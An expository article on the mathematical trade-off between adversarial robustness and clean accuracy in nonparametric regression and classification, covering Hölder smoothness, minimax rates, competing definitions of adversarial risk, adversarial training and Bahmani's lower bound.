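# Adversarial robustness and standard accuracy of statistical estimators: when they conflict, and what smoothness implies

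## The basic definitions of accuracy, attack and smoothness

An estimator is a procedure that turns a sample of data into a guess about something unknown. In regression and classification, the unknown is a function linking an input (such as a patient's measurements or the pixels of an image) to a response, which is a number in regression and a label in classification. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which the fitted function still predicts well after someone has deliberately altered the input, usually by an amount a person would hardly notice. Much of the interest came from image recognition, where a series of studies found that tiny changes to an image fooled the best neural networks of the day. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites these studies and sets out what is now the usual formulation.

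Statisticians have since asked whether a rule that resists altered inputs predicts worse on unaltered ones. Researchers have proved that the two goals conflict under some assumptions and are compatible under others. The answer depends largely on smoothness, meaning how quickly the true function can change between nearby inputs.

### A fitted curve under attack

A convenient first example is a textbook figure reproduced in Tibshirani and Wasserman's lecture notes, *Nonparametric Regression* (2019). It shows 100 points with inputs $X$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and responses $Y = \sin(4X)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/3. The prediction at an input $x$ is the average response of the 30 training points nearest to $x$.

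Suppose a user wants a prediction at $x = 0.8$, and an adversary can shift the input by up to 0.05 before the rule receives it. The true curve is steep there. Its height is about −0.06 at 0.8, 0.14 at 0.75 and −0.26 at 0.85. Even someone who knew the curve exactly would be wrong by 0.2 if they read it at either shifted input. Near the crest, at $x = 0.4$, the same shift causes an error of at most 0.03.

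Noise in the data also makes the fitted rule vulnerable to attack. Its thirty neighbours occupy a window about 0.3 wide. Sliding the window by 0.05 drops roughly five points at one end and adds five at the other, and the noise in those ten points typically changes the average by about 0.06. If the rule instead copied the single nearest response, the prediction would typically jump by about 0.8, because the shift would replace one noisy response with another. How far a prediction moves under attack therefore depends on both the steepness of the true function and how the estimator handles noise.

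### Clean risk and adversarial risk

The general model replaces the sine curve with an unknown function $f$:

$$Y = f(X) + \xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}(\xi \mid X) = 0.$$

Here the regression function $f(x) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X = x)$ is the expected response at $x$, and $\xi$ is noise. The statistician builds an estimate $\hat f$ from $n$ independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$. Most of what follows uses the set-up of *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025), which assumes that the inputs fill the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ without very dense or very empty regions, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

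The standard or clean risk of $\hat f$ is its average squared distance from the truth at a fresh, unperturbed input:

$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat f(X) - f(X)\bigr|^2 .$$

The average is over both the training sample and the new input. Comparing predictions with observed responses instead gives a larger value, because it adds the variance of the noise. In the sine example this variance is 1/3, and no estimator can remove it.

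To describe an attack, let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs to which the adversary may move $x$. This is the perturbation set. It always contains $x$ itself, and the attack radius $r$ is the largest distance between an input and a point in its set. The adversarial risk lets the adversary choose the most damaging point for each input:

$$R_A(\hat f) = \mathbb{E} \sup_{x' \in A(X)} \bigl|\hat f(x') - f(X)\bigr|^2 .$$

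The rule receives $x'$, but the correct answer is still $f(X)$, the value at the original input. Other scoring targets are possible, such as the observed $Y$. If $A(x)$ contains only $x$, the adversarial risk equals the clean risk. The adversarial risk is never smaller than the clean risk, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged.

The adversarial risk can be far larger than the clean risk. Peng and Yang give an extreme case with one input dimension, $f = 0$ everywhere, and an attack radius of only $e^{-n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The estimator is very accurate except at about $e^n$ evenly spaced points, where its error does not shrink as $n$ grows. A random input almost surely misses all of these points, so they do not affect the clean risk. But every input has one of them within the attack radius, so the adversarial risk does not go to zero.

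Perturbations are usually limited to a ball in some norm. An $\ell_2$ ball contains all points within Euclidean distance $r$, while an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which Mądry and colleagues used for images, allows every coordinate to change by up to $r$ at once. The two differ a lot when inputs have many coordinates. With 100 coordinates, a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball lies at Euclidean distance $10r$ from the center. If the dimension stays fixed while the sample grows, the choice of norm affects only constant factors. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by Peng and Yang, accordingly finds that this choice does not change the best achievable rate over the standard smooth class.

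These definitions concern attacks on test inputs, where the training data are clean and the adversary acts after the fit. Corruption of the training data is a separate problem, though the literature often describes it in the same terms. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion attacks, which modify test samples after deployment, from data poisoning, which inserts or modifies training samples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025) study a form of poisoning in which an adversary overwrites up to $q$ of the $n$ training responses before a smoothing spline (a curve with a penalty on its bending) is fitted. They prove that the error still goes to zero if $q$ becomes a negligible fraction of $n$, but that no estimator can achieve this if the fraction stays constant. Their result does not cover changes to test inputs.

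### Lipschitz and Hölder smoothness

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its values at two points never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

Hölder smoothness extends this to a range of conditions indexed by a number $\beta > 0$. For $\beta$ up to 1, the condition is $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x-x'\|^{\beta}$, so $\beta = 1$ is the Lipschitz case and smaller values permit sharper local changes. For $\beta > 1$, let $m$ be the largest integer strictly below $\beta$. The derivatives of order $m$ must exist and satisfy the same inequality with exponent $\beta - m$. Peng and Yang also require the function and all its derivatives up to order $m$ to be bounded by a fixed constant.

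Three functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show what the scale measures.

- $\beta = 1/2$: $f(x) = \sqrt{|x - 1/2|}$ has a cusp in the middle. A step of 0.01 away from the cusp changes the value by 0.1.
- $\beta = 1$: $f(x) = |x - 1/2|$ has a corner instead, and a step of 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.01.
- $\beta = 2$: $f(x) = (x - 1/2)\,|x - 1/2|$ has no corner, but its slope, $2|x-1/2|$, does. A step of 0.01 from the middle changes the value by only 0.0001. The same step from the right-hand end changes it by 0.0099.

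That last figure is the one to remember. A function with $\beta = 2$ bends gently, which does not make it flat, and an adversary can attack wherever the slope is greatest. The general bound follows in two steps. If $\beta \le 1$, the definition itself gives a change of at most $L r^{\beta}$ within radius $r$. If $\beta > 1$, every first partial derivative is at most some constant $C$, so the gradient has length at most $\sqrt{d}\,C$, and a straight path of length $r$ changes the value by at most $\sqrt{d}\,C r$. Together,

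$$\sup_{\|x'-x\| \le r} |f(x') - f(x)| \;\lesssim\; r^{\min(1,\beta)},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". Smoothness beyond $\beta = 1$ does not improve the exponent.

The bound on first derivatives matters here. Tibshirani and Wasserman define the class for $\beta = 2$ by restricting only how fast the slope changes, which is common in textbooks and harmless for their purposes. But that definition allows straight lines of any steepness, so no single bound on how much a function changes within radius $r$ could hold for the whole class.

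### Bandwidth, bias and variance

So far, smoothness has been a property of the true function. Local averaging is the clearest example of how an estimator can use it. The prediction at $x$ is the mean response of all training points within distance $h$ of $x$, where $h$ is called the bandwidth.

Two errors pull it in opposite directions. Bias is the gap between the average prediction, over many repetitions of the sample, and the truth. It arises because the window includes points where $f$ takes other values. If $f$ is Lipschitz, none of those values differs from $f(x)$ by more than $Lh$, so the squared bias is at most $L^2h^2$. Variance is the scatter of the prediction from one sample to the next. A window of radius $h$ in $d$ dimensions catches a number of points proportional to $nh^d$, and averaging that many noisy responses leaves a variance proportional to $1/(nh^d)$. Tibshirani and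 Wasserman give the resulting bound on the clean risk, with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$R(\hat f) \le c_1 h^2 + \frac{c_2}{n h^d}.$$

At the crest of the sine curve, where the true value is 1, the mean of 30 neighbours has an expected value of about 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. Using 60 neighbours reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, but the window then includes more of the slopes, which lowers the expected value to 0.78. A single neighbour has almost no bias but a standard deviation of 0.58. Using 30 neighbours gives the smallest squared error by a wide margin.

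Setting the two terms of the bound equal gives $h$ of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ and a clean risk of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. When $\beta$ exceeds 1, local polynomial regression can do better than a plain average. It fits a polynomial of degree $m$ to the points in the window, which takes care of the part of $f$ that a Taylor expansion predicts and leaves a bias of order $h^{\beta}$. Balancing $h^{2\beta}$ against $1/(nh^d)$ then gives

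$$h \asymp n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}, \qquad R(\hat f) \lesssim n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $\asymp$ means "of the same order as".

Could a cleverer method beat this? Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that none can, at least in the exponent. The relevant notion is the minimax rate. For each estimator one finds the function in the class on which it does worst, and then asks how fast that worst-case risk can shrink with $n$ under the best choice of estimator. For squared error over the Hölder class the answer is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which local polynomials attain. (Stone stated the rate for the error before squaring, so his exponent is half as large.)

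| Smoothness $\beta$ | Largest change of $f$ within radius $r$ | Minimax clean risk, $d=1$ | Minimax clean risk, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | order $r^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/11}$ |
| 1 | order $r$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| 2 | order $r$ | $n^{-4/5}$ | $n^{-2/7}$ |

The worst-case risk falls much more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions. Halving it takes a little under three times as much data for a Lipschitz function of one variable, and 64 times as much for a Lipschitz function of ten. When $\beta$ rises from 1 to 2, the clean risk falls faster but the second column does not change. Extra smoothness therefore helps the statistician learn $f$ but does not reduce the order of the change an adversary can cause in the value of $f$ itself.

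Minimax rates are pessimistic because they describe the hardest function in the class. Tibshirani and Wasserman suggest that prediction in high dimensions sometimes works because real regression functions satisfy stronger conditions, at least approximately. The rate for local averaging also improves if the inputs lie on a smooth, lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, because the surface's dimension then replaces $d$.

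### Labels, the Bayes classifier and adversarial training

In binary classification $Y$ is 0 or 1, and the regression function becomes a probability, $\eta(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$. The definitions of smoothness carry over to $\eta$ unchanged. For a classifier $g$, which assigns a label to every input, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write the adversarial risk as

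$$L_r(g) = \mathbb{E} \sup_{\|x'-X\|_2 \le r} \mathbf{1}\{g(x') \ne Y\},$$

the probability that at least one input within reach receives the wrong label. At $r = 0$ this is the clean risk, the ordinary error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus it.

The classifier with the lowest clean risk is the Bayes classifier, which predicts 1 wherever $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. It still makes mistakes: where $\eta(x) = 0.9$, one label in ten is a 0. The excess clean risk of any other classifier is

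$$L_0(g) - L_0(g^*) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\eta(X) - \tfrac12|\;\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \ne g^*(X)\}\bigr],$$

with $g^*$ the Bayes classifier. Disagreeing with it where $\eta = 0.51$ raises the chance of error by only 0.02; where $\eta = 0.95$, by 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues stress that attacks behave differently in classification than in regression. However smooth $\eta$ is, the predicted label jumps from 0 to 1 where $\eta$ crosses one half. If both predicted labels occur within the attack radius of an input, the adversary can make the classifier wrong whichever label is correct. The effect of an attack therefore depends on how much probability lies near the boundary between the predicted classes, which a bound on the change in $\eta$ does not determine by itself.

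Adversarial training is the best-known way of fitting a rule with attacks in mind. Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ of a model to minimise the average loss $\ell$ on the training points. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, each point first moves to wherever the loss is greatest. On a finite sample, and with an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \ell(\theta, X_i + \delta, Y_i).$$

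The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For neural networks nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the input a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into the ball if it has left. They then update the parameters with an ordinary training step at the shifted input. To check the search, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that isolated points with higher loss could still exist, in which case the loss reached in training understates the true worst case.

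The definition of adversarial risk does not require adversarial training, however. Peng and Yang's estimator fits local polynomials to the clean sample without searching for attacks, and it widens the bandwidth when the attack radius is large. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training can match the estimator's rate.

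## What counts as a trade-off, and how an attacked prediction is scored

Researchers who disagree about the trade-off are often defending different claims. Tsipras et al. (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that clean accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple setting. Yang et al. (2020) conclude in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the two don't inherently conflict on image benchmarks, and they attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods. Both can be right, because "trade-off" can refer to at least four claims, and proving one may not settle the others. Whether there is a trade-off also depends on which value counts as correct after an adversary changes the input.

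### Four claims that share a name

The strongest claim is that there is a population conflict, in which no rule attains both the lowest clean risk and the lowest adversarial risk, even if the statistician knows the distribution of the data. More data therefore cannot remove the conflict. Proving such a conflict requires a calculation for a stated distribution and attack radius, and finding one rule that attains both minima disproves it.

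Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label equals the input. If $r$ is below 0.5, a threshold at 0.5 makes no errors, with or without an attack. If $r$ is above 1, the adversary can move each input onto the other. Any rule that labels both clean inputs correctly is then wrong on every attacked input, while a rule that always answers 0 is wrong only half the time. The constant rule is more robust, but its clean risk is 1/2, so this is a population conflict.

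An attack can also raise the lowest attainable risk without creating a conflict. At $r = 0.6$ both inputs can reach the point 0.5, so every rule has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. A threshold at 0.65 attains that minimum and still labels both clean inputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case attacks raise the lowest attainable risk even when the distribution is known, but that result alone does not establish a conflict.

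*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) bounds the size of a population conflict in classification. Suppose at most 1% of inputs lie within the attack radius of the Bayes classifier's boundary. An attack then adds at most 0.01 to the Bayes classifier's risk. The most robust classifier has no higher risk under attack, so its clean risk is also within 0.01 of the minimum. The two classifiers may still disagree on half of all inputs if the labels are random, because disagreeing with the Bayes classifier adds almost nothing to the risk where $\eta$ is close to one half. Evidence for a conflict therefore has to be a difference in risk rather than a difference in predictions.

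The trade-off also depends on the type of attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) considers an adversary who shifts the data distribution, and identifies the pairs of clean and adversarial risk for which no rule can lower both. It covers linear regression and a two-class Gaussian model, and reports a Euclidean case in which the two risks do not conflict.

When an estimator must learn the rule from a sample, a trade-off claim may concern how fast it learns. A rate conflict means that no single estimator attains both the minimax rate for clean risk and the minimax rate for adversarial risk over the same class of problems. Proving a rate conflict requires a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every estimator that learns at the optimal clean rate, so showing that one method fails is not enough. A single estimator that attains both rates refutes the claim.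 Zhang and colleagues prove a rate conflict for classification over a range of attack radii, including an example in which both excess risks go to zero. Rates ignore constant factors, so the absence of a rate conflict does not rule out a population conflict.

A finite-sample gap is a difference in clean risk between the robust and the ordinary estimator that closes as the sample grows, with the distribution and the attack radius held fixed. Measurements must cover several sample sizes to show the gap shrinking, and showing that it closes with unlimited data takes a proof. If the difference provably stays above zero for the best possible estimators, it is not a finite-sample gap. A measured curve that levels off above zero is ambiguous, because a poor training method could also produce it.

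The weakest claim is that a particular training method loses clean accuracy that another would keep. To establish such a training shortfall, one must find a method that raises clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, using the same data, model and attack. Refuting the claim is much harder, because it requires a proof that no method could do better. Yang and colleagues make this claim about image classifiers, arguing that existing methods either let the network's output change too quickly near the data or generalise too poorly.

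### Three targets for the same prediction

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. Definitions differ partly in their target. They may compare the prediction at the moved input $x'$ with the observed response $Y$, the truth $f(x)$ at the original input (as in the regression risk $R_A$), or the truth $f(x')$ at the moved input.

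Take $f(x) = x$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 and $r = 0.2$, and let the rule be the true function itself. An adversary who has seen $Y$ shifts the input so that the prediction moves away from $Y$. The error grows from $|\xi|$ to $|\xi| + 0.2$, and its average square is

$$\mathbb{E}(|\xi| + 0.2)^2 = 0.25 + 0.4\,\mathbb{E}|\xi| + 0.04 \approx 0.45,$$

because $\mathbb{E}|\xi|$ is about 0.40. Against $f(x)$ the largest error is exactly 0.2, which gives a squared risk of 0.04. Against $f(x')$ there is no error at all.

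These figures describe only one rule, and a trade-off requires a comparison. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the adversary can move them slightly outside that range. We can then compare this rule with one that always predicts 0.5.

| Target | True function $f(x)=x$ | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$, no attack | 0 | 0.08 |
| $Y$, which the adversary has seen | 0.45 | 0.33 |
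| $Y$, which the adversary has not seen | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| $f(x)$ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| $f(x')$ | 0 | 0.22 |

If the adversary sees $Y$, the constant beats the true function under attack but loses on clean inputs, which is a population conflict. The constant loses under attack too if the adversary does not see $Y$. Peng and Yang show that the squared risk in this second case is always the noise variance plus the risk against $f(x)$, here 0.25 + 0.04. They consider this case more common in practice, since the response usually comes after the prediction. Their adversary must still know both the fitted rule and $f$ to find the worst shift.

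Conflicts can also occur when the target is $f(x)$. If the inputs lie only between 0 and 0.4, the constant 0.2 has an adversarial risk of 0.013, lower than the true function's 0.04. The best linear coefficient also depends on the target, as shown in the section on linear regression.

Scoring against $f(x')$ removes the population conflict by definition. The true function has no error at any input, so it has none at the worst input in any neighbourhood. It also has the lowest possible clean risk, so it minimises both risks regardless of the data's properties. The other three claims can still hold, because an estimate from a finite sample has errors, and an adversary can search for the largest error in the neighbourhood.

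### An attacker who changes the truth

Whether $f(x')$ is the right target depends on whether the true inputs have changed or only the recorded ones. Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's risk from a blood-pressure reading, and someone alters the reading in the file. The prediction may be exactly right for a patient with the altered reading, but the actual patient still has the original blood pressure, so the prediction is off by $f(x') - f(x)$. Scoring it against $f(x')$ would give an error of zero and hide the harm. If the hospital instead starts admitting patients with lower blood pressure, the readings are accurate and $f(x')$ is the correct target. Peng and Yang describe this second situation as a shift in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of the response at each input unchanged.

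Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had already separated the corresponding definitions for classification. An attack may count as successful if the predicted label at $x'$ differs from the classifier's own label at $x$, from the true label at $x$, or from the true label at $x'$. They call the comparison with the true label at $x$ "corrupted instance", because the task is to recover the original input's label from a damaged copy. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right at $x$ and the true label is constant within the attack radius. Otherwise they can differ widely. Only the comparison with the true label at $x'$ guarantees that a perfect classifier has zero adversarial risk, and Diochnos and colleagues use it by default. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues proved their conflict between robustness and accuracy under the corrupted-instance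 definition.

Scoring at the moved point can also be the stricter choice. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random bits, where the true label is 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has three bits and the learned classifier's list has twenty. Their formulas imply that an adversary has to flip ten bits on average to change the classifier's output, so by that measure it looks robust. But at most four flips make it wrong about the moved input. Switching on the three relevant bits usually changes the true label to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

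*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial risk using a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, and disregards any attack that changes the reference label. This definition would not count the four-flip attacks on the twenty-bit classifier, because they change the true label. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, every rule that minimises the clean risk plus any multiple of this adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict at the population level. The conflict returns if the reference makes mistakes that a Bayes classifier would not, because copying those mistakes then lowers the adversarial risk. The paper also shows that the usual definition of adversarial risk produces no conflict if the Bayes label almost never changes within the attack radius.

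Accuracy can also be treated as a constraint. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) maximizes robustness only among classifiers that match the Bayes classifier's accuracy, so accuracy takes priority when the two conflict. The region of protection around each input adapts to the data.

### The proposal to redefine robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply the moved-point target to predicted probabilities. The true label probabilities at $x$ are $p_x$, and the model's are $q_x$. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The usual robust error takes the largest KL divergence between $p_x$ and $q_{x'}$ over points $x'$ within the attack radius of $x$, then averages over inputs $x$. Minimising this error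 pushes the model towards constant probabilities around each input, even where the true probabilities change. The true distribution is therefore not, in general, the most robust model of itself, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares $p_{x'}$ with $q_{x'}$ instead, so the true distribution minimises it.

Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on real data, because doing so requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input. Pang and colleagues get round this with a bound. If a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality replaces the KL divergence, then

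$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D(p_x, p_{x'}).$$

The constant $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true function within the attack radius. In the regression example with absolute error, $C = 0.2$, so the true function has a usual error of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0. Any model whose usual error is below $C$ must have a positive SCORE, because it is smoother than the true function. In a one-dimensional simulation with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE fell at first, then began to rise once training pushed the usual error below about 0.12.

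The bound suggests training with a loss based on distance. Plain distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues used squared error. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the intensity range. One of the training methods, TRADES, adds to the clean loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. On a small network, using squared error and capping the loss raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and its robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. In ordinary adversarial training, the same change added 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy.

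This is good evidence of a training shortfall, since a different loss recovered clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but it does not show that the whole gap is avoidable. In a larger network trained with extra generated images, reducing the weight on the TRADES penalty from 4 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 89.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 61.1% to 60.1%.

The redefinition also explains less about measured accuracy than the paper's title suggests. Pang and colleagues assume that the true label, though not necessarily its probability, stays constant within the attack radius. Under that assumption, the old and new definitions give the same error rate, and the Bayes classifier was already optimal for both standard and robust accuracy. The redefinition therefore corrects the training objective but leaves the usual test unchanged.

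Earlier work had raised further difficulties that apply to SCORE. Chowdhury and Urner propose a robust loss that depends on the Bayes classifier, and concede that it is not straightforward to estimate from a sample. SCORE has the same weakness because its bounds contain $C$, which is unknown outside simulations. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness and accuracy are separate properties, without implying that they conflict. SCORE merges them by measuring accuracy at the worst nearby point, and a user cannot tell from a low value how far an attack can move the output, which the hospital with the altered file needs to know.

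Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off can remain when data are limited. Their guarantee applies to the average over the true distribution, and they expect a model trained on SCORE to approach the truth only as the sample grows.

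## The conflict that arises when every accurate predictor is steep

If every accurate predictor is steep and therefore easy to attack, no predictor can be both accurate and robust. Bahmani (2024) expressed this idea as an inequality in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* and extended the work in a 2025 revision. The inequality holds for any predictor and any data distribution. It does not involve sampling, so it concerns the conflict at the population level, not how fast an estimator learns.

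### An inequality for the sum of the two risks

Let $g$ be any predictor. Bahmani compares its output with the observed response $Y$, which the adversary has seen, and halves the squared loss:

$$R_0(g) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(g(X)-Y)^2, \qquad R_r(g) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}(g(x')-Y)^2 .$$

The argument needs one property of the loss: two predictions that are both close to the same response must be close to each other. For squared loss this follows from $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. For any predictions $u$ and $u'$ and any response $y$,

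$$\tfrac12(u-y)^2 + \tfrac12(u'-y)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14(u-u')^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac16(u-u')^2 .$$

The factor 1/4 would be enough here. Bahmani's general condition also allows the two responses to differ, which splits the gap between $u$ and $u'$ into three steps and makes the factor 1/6.

Now let $u$ be the prediction at the clean input, $u'$ the prediction at the attacked input and $y$ the observed response. Taking the worst $x'$ and averaging turns the left side into the sum of the two risks. The right side becomes one sixth of

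$$S_r(g) = \mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}|g(x')-g(X)|^2 ,$$

the mean local sharpness of $g$. This is the average of the largest squared change that the adversary can cause in the prediction. A constant has sharpness 0, and a straight line with slope $b$ has sharpness $b^2r^2$.

Noise enters by a similar step. Let $Y'$ be a second response drawn independently at the same input. No single prediction can be close to both $Y$ and $Y'$ if they lie far apart, so the clean risk is at least $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|^2/12$, and so is the adversarial risk. Together,

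$$R_0(g) + R_r(g) \;\ge\; \tfrac16\max\bigl\{S_r(g),\; \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|^2\bigr\}.$$

If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise term contributes $\sigma^2/3$ to the lower bound. This is less than the $\sigma^2$ we can get without the theorem, because each risk is at least $\sigma^2/2$. Only the sharpness term concerns attacks.

The argument also works for other losses with a similar property. For predicted probabilities and KL divergence, Bahmani uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their divergence. The result has the same form, with absolute differences summed over the classes. For the misclassification rate, the sharpness term becomes the boundary susceptibility, which is the probability that the classifier gives more than one label within the attack radius of a random input. Zhang and colleagues base their rates for two-class problems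 on the same quantity. Adding the clean risk is unnecessary here, because the adversarial risk alone is at least as large as the boundary susceptibility.

### How tight the inequality is

Suppose again that the rule $g(x) = x$ is also the true function, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and $r = 0.2$. Under the halved loss, the clean risk is 0.125 and the adversarial risk is about 0.225, for a sum of about 0.35. The sharpness is 0.04, so the sharpness term gives a lower bound of about 0.007, while the noise term gives one of about 0.083. Even the larger bound is less than a quarter of the true sum, so the inequality can compare only orders of magnitude.

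Taking square roots gives a tighter relation, and one that also works in the other direction. The error at the attacked input differs from the error at the clean input by at most the change in the prediction. Write $\bar R_0$ and $\bar R_r$ for the risks without the factor of one half. The triangle inequality for root mean squares then gives

$$\bigl|\sqrt{S_r(g)} - \sqrt{\bar R_0(g)}\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar R_r(g)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar R_0(g)} + \sqrt{S_r(g)} .$$

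If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its sharpness is at most $L^2r^2$, and so

$$\bar R_r(g) \;\le\; \bigl(\sqrt{\bar R_0(g)} + L r\bigr)^2 .$$

This is a converse to Bahmani's result, since it shows that an accurate predictor with a small Lipschitz constant is also robust. In the example, the upper bound is $(0.5+0.2)^2 = 0.49$, close to the actual 0.45. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves it for linear predictors, along with a lower bound of $\bar R_0 + L^2r^2$, which is 0.29 in the example. Both bounds follow from the exact formula in the next section.

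Noise causes much of the slack because it contributes to both risks but not to the sharpness. If the target is $f(x)$ instead of $Y$, the lower bound with square roots holds with equality in the example.

Other losses have similar upper bounds. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) considers losses that are Lipschitz in the prediction, such as the hinge loss used in classification. An attack then raises the loss by at most $r$ times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the predictor. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) treats squared loss when predictions and responses lie between $-B$ and $B$. In that case, an attack raises the loss by at most a constant times $B$ times the largest change in the prediction. The printed constant is 3, but expanding the squares gives 4.

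### When steepness creates a trade-off

Let $R^*$ be the lowest clean risk in some class of predictors. If a predictor's clean and adversarial risks are both below $cR^*$, Bahmani's inequality limits its sharpness to $12cR^*$. So if every predictor with nearly minimal clean risk has a sharpness far above $R^*$, none of them can have an adversarial risk close to $R^*$. Bahmani summarizes this by saying that robustness reduces accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

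The inequality bounds a sum from below, and the sum may be large simply because no rule withstands the attack. It therefore does not establish that giving up accuracy would improve robustness, as that wording suggests. Proving a conflict at the population level also requires showing that another rule has lower adversarial risk.

Ribeiro and Schön adapt an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which the response $y$ is standard Gaussian and each of $m$ features equals $y/\sqrt m$ plus independent noise of variance $1/m$. Summing the features with weights $1/\sqrt m$ predicts $y$ with a mean squared error of $1/m$. But the coefficients of any linear predictor that tracks $y$ must sum to about $\sqrt m$, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, which can shift every feature by up to $r$, can change the prediction by about $r\sqrt m$ or more. With 10,000 features and $r = 0.1$, the accurate predictor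 has a clean risk of 0.0001 and an adversarial risk above 100. There is a population conflict because always predicting 0 is less accurate but more robust, with a risk of 1 whether or not there is an attack.

In other cases the accurate rule is steep, but no other rule in the class has lower adversarial risk. Remove the noise from the earlier example, so that $Y = X$ exactly, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and $r = 0.2$. Among straight lines, only the true one has zero clean risk. Its sharpness of 0.04 is infinitely larger than $R^* = 0$, so Bahmani's premise holds. But it also has the lowest adversarial risk of any straight line, 0.04 if the squared error is not halved. Flattening the line to a slope of 0.9 about its midpoint makes it less sensitive but raises the adversarial risk to 0.042, because the extra clean error outweighs the reduction in sensitivity.

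With the noise put back, the sharpness is well below the noise variance of 0.25, so the true function counts as smooth and the premise no longer holds. But as the previous section showed, the constant 0.5 still has a lower error under attack than the true function (0.33 versus 0.45). The inequality ignores constant factors, and a conflict of this size falls within them.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) bounds the lowest attainable adversarial risk, which also limits how far the most robust predictor's clean risk can be above the minimum. Suppose that, for the predictor with the lowest clean risk $R^*$, the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input. If an attack can move the input by at most $r$, that predictor's adversarial risk is at most $R^* + Kr$. The most robust predictor's adversarial risk is no higher than this, and its clean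 risk is no higher than its adversarial risk, so its clean risk exceeds $R^*$ by at most $Kr$.

For losses that are convex in the input, the same paper shows that the best adversarial risk exceeds $R^*$ by at least $r$ times the minimum, over the class, of the average size of the loss gradient. If the class contains a constant predictor, that minimum is zero, and the bound implies only that the best adversarial risk is at least $R^*$.

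Liu and colleagues also bound the clean excess risk of a network fitted by adversarial training, and their bound contains a term proportional to $r$. They conclude that robustness can hurt accuracy, but an upper bound that grows with $r$ does not prove that the risk itself grows.

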